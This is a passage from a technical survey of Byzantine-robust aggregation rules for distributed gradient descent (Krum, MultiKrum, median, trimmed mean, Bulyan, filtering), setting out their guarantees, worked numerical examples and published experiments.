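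A different argument avoids the difficulty and gives a much better result. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight variant of Krum, in which each vector disregards f others instead of f + 1, and compares the output with the average of all the honest workers. Nobody selects that group by its values, so its average does have mean g. The paper proves that, for any vectors whatever, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most

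6 · ( 1 + f/(n − 2f) )

times the honest vectors' own mean squared distance from that average. The factor is 10 for seven workers and 8 for fifty. Taking square roots, the first part of the resilience condition holds if the gradient is more than about 3.2 times the noise with seven workers, and 2.8 times with fifty. The steep growth of η with n therefore came from the way the 2017 proof counted cases, at least as far as this variant is concerned. The variant also works for any f below n/2, which is the best possible.

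### What convergence means here

Blanchard and colleagues use the resilience condition to derive a convergence theorem that doesn't require the loss to be convex. The theorem assumes a smooth loss that never falls below zero, and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as γ = 1/t. Far from the origin, the gradient must point outwards clearly enough that the updates push the parameters back. The noise condition, ησ ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖ · sin θ, must hold at every parameter setting x. Under these assumptions, the gradients ∇Q(xₜ) converge to zero with probability one.

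The noise assumption is the problematic one, because the gradient is zero at a stationary point and the inequality can hold there only if the noise is zero too. *Fall of Empires* (2019) argues that the assumption is therefore less likely to hold the better training goes.

The original paper acknowledges this and gives the theorem a weaker interpretation, in which the parameters reach a region where ‖∇Q‖ ≤ ησ and the loss is "almost flat". Inside the region, Byzantine workers can bias the server's choice without standing out from the noise. If the loss is x²/2, the gradient is x, and with seven workers the region extends 7.35σ to either side of the minimum. The theorem doesn't establish where in that region training will end up. A single honest worker, with the same noise and the same shrinking learning rates, would converge to the minimum. Mini-batches a hundred times as large make the region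 ten times narrower but don't eliminate it.

One can check the assumption during training. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) estimated the ratio of noise to gradient over the first 100 steps for several batch sizes, and compared it with the limit that an extension of Krum requires. The limit tightens as f grows, and according to the paper, an adversary can break the guarantee once the measured ratio exceeds it. Checking only the first 100 steps is lenient, because gradients usually shrink later in training.

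### MultiKrum

Krum uses one worker's gradient per round and discards the rest. MultiKrum computes the same scores but averages the k vectors with the lowest scores (the papers write m for k). It reduces to Krum when k = 1 and to the plain average when k = n. The first version of the 2017 paper proposed a slower method, which runs Krum, removes the selected vector and repeats. It mentioned the one-pass version as an alternative whose resilience nobody had proved.

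For the seven workers, with k = 5, the rules compare as follows. The honest mean is 1.02.

| The Byzantine workers send | Plain average | Krum | MultiKrum, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3.59 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| −11.1 and −1 | −1 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 1.4 and 1.4 | 1.13 | 1.4 | 1.26 |

In the first two rows, the five workers with the lowest scores are the five honest workers, so MultiKrum recovers their mean. In the last row, it averages the three copies of 1.4 with 1.2 and 0.9. The two colluders' values replace the honest 0.6 and 1.0, making the result 24% too high. This error is smaller than Krum's 37% but larger than the plain average's.

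### The 2017 experiments

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) describe their experiments in the patent application *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*. In the main test, they trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to recognize spam, using 20 workers and mini-batches of three emails. A third of the workers were Byzantine and sent random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 200. Averaging made no progress under this attack, while Krum learned as fast as it did without an attack. When all workers were honest, though, Krum was clearly slower than averaging.

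Another experiment used a stronger attack to test whether larger mini-batches would close that gap. In this attack, 45% of the workers computed the gradient on the entire dataset, reversed it and multiplied it by a large factor. The experiment measured the error after 500 rounds on spam filtering and handwritten digit recognition (MNIST). With mini-batches of 20, Krum under attack was as accurate as averaging with no attackers. Results were similar for a convolutional network on the digits.

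If this test also used 20 workers, nine of them were Byzantine. The theorem then does not apply, because it requires n > 2f + 2, and 2f + 2 is exactly 20. Krum's success still has a simple explanation. Krum scores each vector by its distances to its nine nearest neighbours. If the nine attackers all send the same vector, each copy has only eight others nearby, and its ninth neighbour is an honest vector very far away, which gives it a very poor score.

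MultiKrum, with k = n − f, did best. On the spam task, it learned as efficiently with a third of the workers Byzantine as averaging did with none, and it was about as fast as averaging when there were no attackers. The experiments also included a mixed rule, which uses the plain average with probability 1/t in round t and Krum otherwise. It learned faster than Krum when all workers were honest and was about as robust against the random vectors. The inventors say a similar convergence proof applies to it, but this is doubtful. The probabilities 1/t have an infinite sum, so the server keeps returning to the plain average, about seven times in the first 500 rounds. In each of those rounds, a single Byzantine worker can move the parameters anywhere.

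The NIPS reviewers were divided about this evidence. One pointed out that the datasets were small enough for a single machine, and that 500 rounds of 100 examples each cover less than one pass through the training set, so the comparison captured only an early phase of training. The same reviewer objected that setting k to n − f requires knowing how many workers are Byzantine. Another voted against the paper because Krum lost so much accuracy when nobody attacked. That reviewer could not think of a case where someone would need distributed training and also expect a third of the machines to be Byzantine.

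Both attacks also used enormous vectors, which are the easiest for a distance-based rule to reject. The experiments show that Krum stops gross corruption, but they did not test colluders whose values stay within the honest range, like the two copies of 1.4.

### AggregaThor

Two years later, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues supplied the missing proof for MultiKrum in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019) and built robust aggregation into TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework. They state that MultiKrum satisfies the angle and moment conditions for n ≥ 2f + 3 and any k up to n − f − 2. The idea is that the expected value of each of the k selected vectors lies within the cone of angle θ around the true gradient, and an average of vectors from a cone stays in the cone.

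The proof in the paper's *Supplementary proofs* is less convincing than the idea. It repeats the step about unbiased neighbours. It also assumes that the worst of the k selected vectors scores no higher than any honest vector, which is true of the winner but not of a vector ranked third. The statement and the derivation also give different formulas for η. For seven workers and k = 3, the statement gives about 5.0 and the derivation gives 7.35.

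The range of k is also narrower than the range commonly used. For seven workers it stops at three, which excludes both k = 5, used in the example, and k = n − f, used in the 2017 experiments. For the variant that disregards f vectors, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a bound for k up to n − f. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give upper and lower bounds for the same range and describe theirs as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

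Damaskinos and colleagues proved a property they call weak resilience. It ensures that training reaches a flat region of the loss, but a Byzantine worker may still influence which one, and the resulting model may predict poorly. Their system also offers Bulyan, a second rule, for stronger protection. When nobody attacked, they measured an overhead of 19% for MultiKrum and 43% for Bulyan compared with ordinary TensorFlow.

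Building the system also exposed a problem that no aggregation rule can solve. TensorFlow let any machine in the cluster run code on any other, so a Byzantine worker could overwrite the parameters directly instead of sending a gradient. Damaskinos and colleagues patched the framework to prevent this. They also made both rules accept infinite and undefined values, which an attacker or a faulty chip may well send.

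The same tolerance also helps with unreliable networks. If packets from a worker go missing, the server can fill the gaps with random numbers and treat that worker as one of the f Byzantine ones. The system could therefore use a faster protocol that doesn't resend lost data, and on congested networks it ran six times as fast as ordinary TensorFlow. However, each worker with an unreliable link counts towards f, so the system can tolerate fewer actual attackers.

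## Median and trimmed mean: how the error shrinks with more data

Krum outputs a single worker's gradient, so it loses the noise reduction that a plain average gets from additional workers. A rule that combines many gradients might keep some of this reduction. The median and the trimmed mean are old statistical rules of this kind, and a server can apply them to gradients one coordinate at a time.

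### Medians and trimming

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server keeps the middle of the n numbers it received for each of the d coordinates. To compute the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it chooses a fraction β, discards the βn largest and βn smallest numbers in each coordinate, and averages the rest.

If two of seven workers are Byzantine, the server should discard the two lowest and two highest numbers. The five honest workers again send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.02.

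| The Byzantine workers send | Plain average | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 3.59 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 and 1.4 | 1.13 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −11.1 and −1 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The trimmed mean discards both 10s, but also the honest 0.6 and 0.9, because the false values could be at either end. This leaves 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The two copies of 1.4 have exactly the same effect. Whatever the two colluders send, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.2 and the trimmed mean between 0.83 and 1.2. The trimmed mean loses this protection if β is too small. If the server discards only one number at each end, one of the 10s remains and the result is 2.9.

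The geometric median treats each gradient as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the received vectors. Using squared distances instead would give the plain average. Each vector in effect pulls on the point with equal force, so a Byzantine vector gains no influence by being far away, and a minority cannot outweigh the rest. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it also gives 1.2 against the first two attacks.

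With several parameters, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can differ. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which lies outside the triangle formed by the three vectors. The geometric median is the centre of the triangle, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

### Averaging in groups first

The robustness of the geometric median has a simple quantitative form. If a fraction 1 − ε of the vectors lie within a distance r of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within

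2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) · r

of it, wherever the other vectors are. For ε = 0.1 that is 2.25r. But r has to be about as large as one worker's noise, so this bound does not shrink when the number of workers grows.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reduced r by averaging gradients within groups before taking a median. The server divides the n workers into k equal groups and takes the geometric median of the k group averages. The result is the plain average when k = 1 and the geometric median of all the gradients when k = n.

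If each worker holds m data points with standard deviation s, a group average covers nm/k points and has standard deviation s√(k/(nm)), so using fewer groups reduces the noise. However, the server takes a plain average within each group, so one Byzantine worker controls its group's average. In the worst case, f Byzantine workers spoil f different groups, and the server needs more than 2f groups to keep the spoilt ones in the minority. The theorem requires slightly more than that because a few honest groups will be inaccurate by chance.

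With k close to 2f, the noise of a group average is about s√(2ε/m). If nobody is Byzantine, the server can use a single group and get the usual sampling error. Leaving out the number of parameters, the error of the trained model is therefore of order

√(ε/m) + 1/√(nm)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers are Byzantine and each worker holds 100 points. The server could form 250 groups of four, which reduces the noise from 0.1s for one worker to 0.05s for a group. If only ten workers are Byzantine, it could form 25 groups of 40 and reduce the noise to 0.016s. The seven workers of the example are too few to group this way, because two Byzantine workers require at least five groups and seven workers do not divide into five or six equal groups.

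The first term of the rate is larger than the unavoidable bias of order ε/√m by a factor of 1/√ε. This factor is about 3 when 10% of the workers are Byzantine and 10 when 1% are. Chen and colleagues suspected that the trade-off between tolerating more Byzantine workers and keeping the error small might come from their proof rather than from the problem.

A server can only approximate the geometric median of the group averages, and the approximation error can grow with the length of the longest average. A Byzantine worker can make that length enormous, so the server has to discard averages above some length before approximating the median.

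### The guarantee for the median

Yin and colleagues showed a year later that the server can reach a better rate without forming groups. In their setting, each honest worker computes the gradient on all its m data points in every round, and the server applies the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. They aim to find the parameters x* that minimize the expected loss on fresh data, not just the loss on the training set.

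The proof for the median assumes that the loss is smooth, so that gradients change gradually as the parameters move, and that the server keeps the parameters within a bounded region. It also assumes that the gradient at a single data point has bounded variance and bounded absolute skewness. The absolute skewness of a random variable is the average cubed distance from its mean, divided by the cube of its standard deviation. It is about 1.6 for a Gaussian and larger for distributions with rare extreme values.

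The strongest result is for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola in every direction. Let λ be the smallest curvature and L the largest. With a learning rate of 1/L, the parameters after T rounds satisfy, with high probability,

‖x_T − x*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ))ᵀ · ‖x₀ − x*‖ + (2/λ) · Δ

The first term is the distance left over from the starting point. If L is ten times λ, it shrinks by 9% per round and falls to a thousandth in about 73 rounds. The second term is an error floor. Here Δ bounds the error of the aggregated gradient, and for the median it is of order

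ε/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m

leaving out logarithms and the number of parameters. The first two terms match the lower bound for any method, and the third is negligible once each worker holds at least as many data points as there are workers.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, it may have a long flat valley, so the distance to x* is no longer a useful measure. The theorem instead bounds how far the loss at x_T exceeds its minimum. This excess is of order Δ times the initial distance to x* after a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ.

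For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the result is weaker. Within a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ², the parameters reach at least one setting where the true gradient has length at most √2 · Δ. Halving the error floor therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The theorem doesn't identify the round in which the gradient is this small, and the server can't find it because it cannot measure the true gradient.

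### Where the three terms come from

Earlier analyses of such medians showed only that the result is about as accurate as one honest worker's, with an error of order 1/√m even when no worker is Byzantine. The improvement comes from an argument that Minsker and Strawn developed in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) for data split across machines without an adversary. Yin and colleagues extended it to Byzantine workers and repeated rounds.

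Take a single coordinate. Each honest worker reports an average of m points, and by the central limit theorem this average is roughly Gaussian around the true gradient, with standard deviation s/√m. About half of the honest reports then lie below the true gradient. At a small distance δ above it, the share below is about

½ + 0.4 · δ√m/s

The median is the point with half of all reports below it. If something changes the share of reports below that point by p, the median moves by about 2.5p · s/√m to compensate.

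Byzantine workers can change the share of worker averages below a given value by about ε. Multiplying this by s/√m, the standard deviation of an honest worker's average, gives the term of order ε/√m. With n workers, chance changes the share by about 1/√n, which gives the term of order 1/√(nm). The share also changes because an average of m points is not exactly Gaussian. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, this change is at most 0.47 times the absolute skewness, divided by √m. Multiplying by s/√m again gives the term of order 1/m.

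This last term is a bias, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Adding workers makes the server's estimate of the median more precise but does not reduce this bias.

An exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 shows when this matters. It is lopsided, with many small values and a few large ones. The median of an average of m such values is about 1 − 1/(3m). Suppose 1% of 10,000 workers are Byzantine and send very large or very small numbers. The errors in the coordinate-wise median are then roughly as follows.

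| Data points per worker | Bias from skewness | Shift by Byzantine workers | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With ten points per worker, the median's bias is eight times the largest error the 100 Byzantine workers can add, but with a thousand points it hardly matters. The bias is therefore mainly a problem for training on phones and similar devices, where very many workers each hold little data.

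The bounds on this bias are loose. Minsker and Strawn give one with an explicit constant, and for the exponential distribution it is about 3.5/m, ten times the actual bias.

The theorem for the median also requires the three changes in the share to add up to less than one half, which can be strict. In a linear regression example, Yin and colleagues bound the absolute skewness by 480, and at that value the condition would require more than 200,000 data points per worker. But the last step of their derivation omits a square root. The derivation supports a bound of √480, or about 22, which lowers the requirement to a little over 400 points per worker.

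Even when nobody attacks, the median of Gaussian reports needs about 57% more data (a factor of π/2) than the plain average to reach the same accuracy. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021) reduce this to about 5% in *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference*. Their server corrects the median using several other quantiles, such as the points below which a quarter and three quarters of the reports lie. In a symmetric distribution, such pairs lie at equal distances on either side of the mean, so they also help estimate it. The correction requires an estimate of s, which the server computes from a batch of its own data.

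### What the trimmed mean changes

For the trimmed mean, Δ is of order

β/√m + 1/√(nm)

with no separate 1/m term. If β is a fixed multiple of ε, this matches the lower bound up to logarithms, even when each worker has only a handful of data points.

The proof starts from the fact that a Byzantine number can survive trimming only if it lies within the range of the honest ones. Suppose β is at least ε and a Byzantine number survives. The server has then discarded at least f numbers above it and f below it. At most f − 1 of these can come from the other Byzantine workers, so there is an honest number on each side. If t is the error of the honest workers' average, and q is the largest error of any single honest worker, the error of the trimmed mean is at most

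(t + 3βq)/(1 − 2β)

If we take 1.02 as the true gradient for the seven workers, t is 0 and q is 0.42, so the bound is 0.84. The two colluders can cause an error of at most 0.19.

The trimmed mean needs a stronger assumption than the median because q depends on the most extreme honest worker. Yin and colleagues require the gradients to be sub-exponential, meaning the probability of a value far from the mean falls at least exponentially with the distance. The largest error among n honest workers then grows only logarithmically with n. With heavier tails, a few honest workers could be far enough from the mean to make the bound useless.

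Trimming a lopsided distribution also causes some bias, but less than taking the median does if the server trims little. In the exponential example with ten points per worker, discarding 1% at each end shifts the result by about 0.004, compared with 0.033 for the median. The term β/√m already covers this shift.

Setting β far above ε loosens the error bound. Suppose 5% of the workers are Byzantine and the server discards 30% of the values at each end to be safe. β is then six times as large as necessary and the bound's denominator is smaller, so the Byzantine part of the bound grows by a factor of 13.5. A large β also weakens the guarantee when every worker is honest.

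### Reusing the same data in every round

The argument about shares is valid only if the parameters are chosen independently of the data, which is no longer true after the first round. Any finite dataset has some parameter settings at which the honest gradients are unusually inaccurate. An adversary who knows all the data could try to steer the model towards one of these settings, so a bound that holds with high probability at each setting separately is not enough.

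Chen et al. and Yin et al. both solve this by covering the region of allowed parameters with a fine grid. They show that the bound probably holds at every grid point at once. Between grid points, the honest gradients change little because the loss is smooth. The Byzantine vectors may change completely, but the bound allows for any vectors the Byzantine machines might send.

The error depends on the number of grid points only through its logarithm. With one parameter, 1,000 workers and 100 points each, a typical grid has about 100,000 points, and the sampling term grows by a factor of about 3.4. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d, which is one way the model's size affects the full bounds.

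### Fewer rounds of communication

Sending a gradient in every round can be slow, particularly over a phone connection, so Yin and colleagues also propose an algorithm with a single round of communication. Each worker trains a complete model on its own data and sends the finished parameters, and the server takes their coordinate-wise median. The error has the same order as that of the multi-round median algorithm, including the 1/m term.

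The proof covers only quadratic losses, such as the squared error in linear regression. Each worker must also have enough data to determine its own model uniquely, which in regression normally means at least as many data points as parameters. This rules out large models trained on small local datasets, whereas a worker can compute a useful gradient from very few points.

Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee*, take an intermediate approach for convex losses, in which the server holds some data of its own. In each round, the server combines the workers' gradients with the median or trimmed mean. It then tilts the loss on its own data so that the slope at the current parameters matches the combined gradient, and minimizes this tilted loss instead of taking one gradient step. This uses the server's data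 for the curvature of the loss and the workers' gradients for a more accurate slope. The method can reach error rates like those above in fewer rounds, provided the server's data resemble the workers' data.

### The MNIST experiments

Yin and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They divided its 60,000 training images randomly among the workers. In the two experiments with many rounds, each Byzantine worker replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and then computed its gradients correctly from the wrong labels. In the one-round experiment, the Byzantine worker trained its model on random labels. The table shows the percentage of test images that the final model classified correctly.

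| Model | Workers (Byzantine) | Average, no attack | Average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional neural network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 (1) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | – |

In the first experiment, two workers out of forty lowered accuracy under the plain average by 11 percentage points, although their gradients were of ordinary size. Both robust rules recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The 0.3-point difference between them means little, since the paper reports a single figure for each setting.

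Both methods did worse on the neural network. Trimming left it 3.6 points below the accuracy without an attack, and the median left it 6.9 points below. It is unclear how much of this loss the Byzantine worker caused, because the paper doesn't report how either method performs when all the workers are honest. With ten workers using a tenth of their data per round, the median may lose some accuracy even without an attack.

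The one-round result shows that the median can help with a loss that the theorem does not cover. The one-round median reached 89.0% accuracy under attack, higher than the 88.0% that ordinary gradient descent reached with no attack in the first experiment. This is probably because the many-round training stopped before converging, so the rows are not a fair comparison of the two algorithms.

These attacks were mild. The Byzantine workers made up 5 or 10% of all workers, and each followed the training procedure on bad data. This is data poisoning, whereas the theorems allow arbitrary behaviour. The Byzantine workers did not look at the honest gradients, coordinate their vectors or adapt to the server's rule. The honest workers also held random samples of the same dataset, which kept their gradients close together and reduced the influence of the false ones on the aggregate.

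## Why high dimension weakens simple rules, and what filtering repairs

With one parameter, the median is hard to improve on. With many parameters, an adversary can cause a larger total error, because small errors in separate coordinates add up. If each of d coordinates is off by b, the whole vector is off by b√d, by Pythagoras's theorem. With a million parameters, that is a thousand times the error in each coordinate.

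### Small errors in many coordinates

Suppose the honest gradients have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in each coordinate, and a tenth of the workers are Byzantine and send an enormous number in every coordinate. This moves the coordinate-wise median by 0.14s in each coordinate, which is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve for one coordinate. Over a million coordinates, the median's Euclidean error is 140s, although the unavoidable error for the whole vector is still of order 0.14s.

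A better method has to consider the coordinates together. An honest gradient deviates from the true one by only about s along the direction in which all coordinates rise together, because its million small deviations mostly cancel. A Byzantine gradient whose deviations all have the same sign stands out in that direction, even if no single coordinate looks unusual.

The geometric median treats each gradient as a whole but has a similar weakness. An honest gradient lies about s√d from the true one, which is 1,000·s here, and the honest gradients lie in nearly perpendicular directions. When the median moves a distance t from the true gradient towards a distant Byzantine cluster, each honest gradient pulls it back with only a fraction t/√(t² + s²d) of its full force. The Byzantine gradients, a tenth of the total, each pull with full force. The forces balance at t ≈ 0.112·s√d, which gives an error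 of about 112·s.

The loss can be larger if the server can assume only that the variance in every direction is at most s². Suppose each coordinate of an honest gradient is independently 3.3s with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.33s. If the Byzantine workers send zeros, a trimmed mean that discards a tenth of the values at each end removes nearly all the nonzero ones. Its error is then 0.33s in each coordinate, or 333s in total.

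This error is of order s√(εd). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states that the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median have worst-case errors of at least this order, while the best possible order is s√ε. At ε = 0.1 and a million parameters, these are 316s and 0.32s, ignoring constants. The paper cites the first bound from earlier work without proving it. For the geometric median, the balance of forces suggests an error of order εs√d, which is smaller but grows just as fast with d. The coordinate-wise median's error can exceed s√(εd), because a skewed distribution can put the median almost s from the mean in every coordinate even with no Byzantine workers.

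### Bulyan and the leeway in one coordinate

An adversary can also put the whole error into a single coordinate. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, point out that two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or greatly in one.

One of the experiments had 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, and a network with about 80,000 parameters. A rough calculation shows how much leeway Krum gives the attacker. If the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, two honest gradients have a squared distance of about 2σ². If every Byzantine worker sends the honest average with γ added to one coordinate, that vector has a squared distance of σ² + γ² from each honest gradient. Krum scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its 28 nearest neighbours, which gives about 56σ²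 for an honest gradient. A Byzantine copy has 26 neighbours at distance zero and only two honest ones, so its score is 2(σ² + γ²).

The rule selects the Byzantine copy when γ is below 5.2σ. The usual noise in one coordinate is only σ/√80,000, so the poisoned coordinate can be off by about 1,500 times that amount.

In the MNIST experiment, the attackers stopped after 50 steps, but the model trained with Krum had not recovered 950 steps later. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a continuing attack by 18 of 39 workers reduced Krum's accuracy by 33% after 1,000 steps. These results don't contradict Krum's convergence theorem, which guarantees that training reaches a flat region of the loss but not that the model is useful. With nine of 39 workers Byzantine, Krum failed on MNIST at a learning rate of 1. At a rate of 0.2, it withstood the attack but learned more slowly.

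El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy, Bulyan, has two stages:

1. The server runs a rule such as Krum, moves the selected gradient to a separate set, and repeats this until the set contains n − 2f gradients.
2. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected gradients and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

A gradient with one poisoned coordinate may pass Bulyan's first stage. In the second, honest gradients are a majority of the selected set, so the poisoned value is far from the median and the server ignores it. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating two Byzantine workers requires at least eleven workers in total, compared with seven for Krum. Only 2f + 1 gradients remain before the last selection, however many workers there are, although the paper justifies its requirement by saying that at least 2f + 3 are available each time Krum runs. Stopping two selections earlier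 would fix this and still leave an honest majority in the selected set.

In tests with 30 honest and nine Byzantine workers, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging the honest gradients alone on both datasets. The server can keep Bulyan's running time at order n²d by computing the distances once and reusing them. In practice, however, running time depends heavily on the implementation. Zhu and colleagues left Bulyan out of a test with 1,000 workers because the version based on Krum took about 200 hours per round.

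Assuming that each coordinate has an equal share of the noise, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of Bulyan's output is, on average, within order σ/√d of any honest worker's value. Over d coordinates, these errors combine to order σ, which can be as large as s√d. Bulyan therefore stops the adversary from concentrating the error in one coordinate, but it does not remove the √d loss for the whole vector.

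### How filtering works

Diakonikolas and colleagues developed a method that does remove this loss when there is enough data. It relies on a connection between the mean and the variance. To move the average of all gradients by a distance Δ, a fraction ε of them must lie Δ/ε away on average. This adds at least

(1 − ε) · Δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. At ε = 0.1, for example, moving the average by s requires Byzantine gradients 10s away, and they raise the variance by 9s². If the variance is small in every direction, the average must therefore be nearly right. If it is large in some direction, the server knows where to look for the culprits.

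In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, filtering goes as follows:

1. The server gives each gradient a weight of 1/n.
2. It computes the weighted average and finds the direction v in which the weighted variance is largest. In linear algebra, v is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If this variance is below a threshold, the server outputs the average and stops.
4. Otherwise, it scores each gradient by its squared distance from the average along v, and reduces its weight by a share equal to its score divided by the highest score.
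5. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and returns to step 2.

The gradient with the highest score loses all its weight in each round, so the procedure runs for at most n rounds. The server must recompute v each round because the adversary may have placed its gradients in several directions. With many workers, the threshold is 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² times the honest variance bound, or about 2.8s² at ε = 0.1.

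### Why the honest gradients lose less weight

Filtering also takes weight from honest gradients, so a proof has to show that the Byzantine ones lose more. Let H be the honest gradients' contribution to the variance along v, which is the weighted sum of their scores, and let B be the Byzantine contribution. Each group loses weight in proportion to its contribution, so it is enough to show that B is larger than H.

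H has two parts. The honest gradients' spread around their own average contributes at most (1 − ε)s². The rest arises because the Byzantine gradients have pulled the overall average away from the honest one. A minority moves the average much less than its own distance from it, and this part is at most εB/(1 − ε). Therefore

H ≤ (1 − ε)s² + εB/(1 − ε)

If H were at least as large as B, this inequality would limit H to (1 − ε)²s²/(1 − 2ε) and the total variance to twice that, or about 2.0s² at ε = 0.1. Rescaling the weights in later rounds can raise the limit on the total to 2.5s², which is still below the threshold of 2.8s². So whenever the server has to continue, B is larger than H and the Byzantine gradients lose more weight than the honest ones. The Byzantine share of the remaining weight falls, and the same argument applies in the next round.

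The Byzantine gradients start with a total weight of ε, so the honest ones lose less than ε. Removing that much honest weight moves the honest average by at most about s√ε. Any Byzantine gradients that survive can shift the result only by the same order, because a larger shift would push the variance above the threshold.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose nine honest workers each send a different pair of numbers from (0, 0) to (2, 2), where each number is 0, 1 or 2. Their average is (1, 1), and their variance is 0.67 in every direction. A tenth worker is Byzantine and sends (−2, −2), which moves the average of all ten to (0.7, 0.7).

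With s² = 0.67, the threshold is 1.87. The variance of all ten gradients is 1.41 in each coordinate, so neither coordinate alone would trigger the filter. The variance along the diagonal is 2.22, which exceeds the threshold, so the server reduces the weights as follows.

| Gradient | Score along the diagonal | Weight lost |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2), Byzantine | 14.58 | 100% |
| (2, 2) | 3.38 | 23% |
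| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 1.28 | 9% each |
| (0, 0) | 0.98 | 7% |
| (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) | 0.18 | 1% each |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.08 | 0.5% each |

The nine honest gradients together lose about half the weight of one gradient, and the Byzantine worker's gradient loses all of its weight. The new average is (0.97, 0.97). The largest remaining variance is 0.69, so the server stops filtering.

The coordinate-wise median gives exactly (1, 1) here, but filtering gains an advantage as the number of coordinates grows. If the Byzantine tenth of workers adds the same amount c to each of a million coordinates, their gradients shift by 1,000c along the diagonal. With unlimited honest data, the filter acts as soon as c exceeds 0.0046s, when the average has moved by about 0.46s in total. The same workers could move the coordinate-wise median by 140s.

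### Rates, breakdown points and computing costs

Zhu and colleagues analysed filtering as the aggregation rule in the same distributed setting as Yin and colleagues, along with a related method called no-regret, which reduces the weights more gradually. For strongly convex losses, the error floors are as follows, in multiples of s and ignoring logarithms and the curvature of the loss.

| Rule | Error floor | Breakdown point | Server's computation |
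|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | √(εd/m + d²/(nm)) | 1/2 | nd |
| No-regret | √(ε/m + d²/(nm)) | 1/6 | (n + d³)d |
| Filtering | √(ε/m + d²/(nm)) | 1/2 | εn²d³ |
| Filtering after bucketing | √(ε/m + d/(nm)) | well below 1/2 | εn²d³ |
| Best possible | √(ε/m + d/(nm)) | 1/2 | – |

Filtering removes the factor d from the first term, which is the effect of the Byzantine workers. The entry for the median is too favourable unless something limits the skewness of the gradients. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) gives the same comparison for machines that exchange gradients with their neighbours instead of with a server.

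The second term, the sampling error, contains d² instead of d because the proof covers the parameter settings with a grid, as Yin and colleagues' proof does. Bucketing avoids the extra factor by averaging gradients within random groups of workers and then filtering the averages, much as Chen and colleagues took the median of group averages. It also works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that protects the workers' data by revealing only the sum of each group's gradients to the server.

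Grouping lowers the breakdown point, since one Byzantine worker spoils its whole group. Zhu and colleagues' theorem sets the number of groups at about f, which is too few. At ε = 0.1, each group would have ten workers, and about 65% of the groups would contain a Byzantine one. The number of groups has to be a sufficiently large multiple of f. Their paper left open whether any practical method can combine the best rate with a breakdown point of one half.

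### Why Yin and colleagues got a smaller Byzantine term

For a single coordinate, Yin and colleagues proved an error bound with a Byzantine term of order ε/√m. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound is √(ε/m), which is about three times as large at ε = 0.1 and ten times as large at ε = 0.01. Both results hold because Yin and colleagues make stronger assumptions about the gradients.

Suppose one data point in a thousand has a gradient of 32s and the rest have a gradient of zero. The mean is 0.032s and the variance is about s². If each worker holds 100 points, about a tenth of the workers have one of the rare points, and their averages stand out. If a tenth of the workers may be Byzantine, the server cannot determine whether these workers are honest. If they are, the mean is 0.032s; if not, it may be zero. With Gaussian data, the adversary could cause a bias of only about 0.014s.

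Yin and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the skewness of the gradients or the thickness of their tails. The absolute skewness in this example is about 32, far too high for their median theorem to apply with 100 points per worker.

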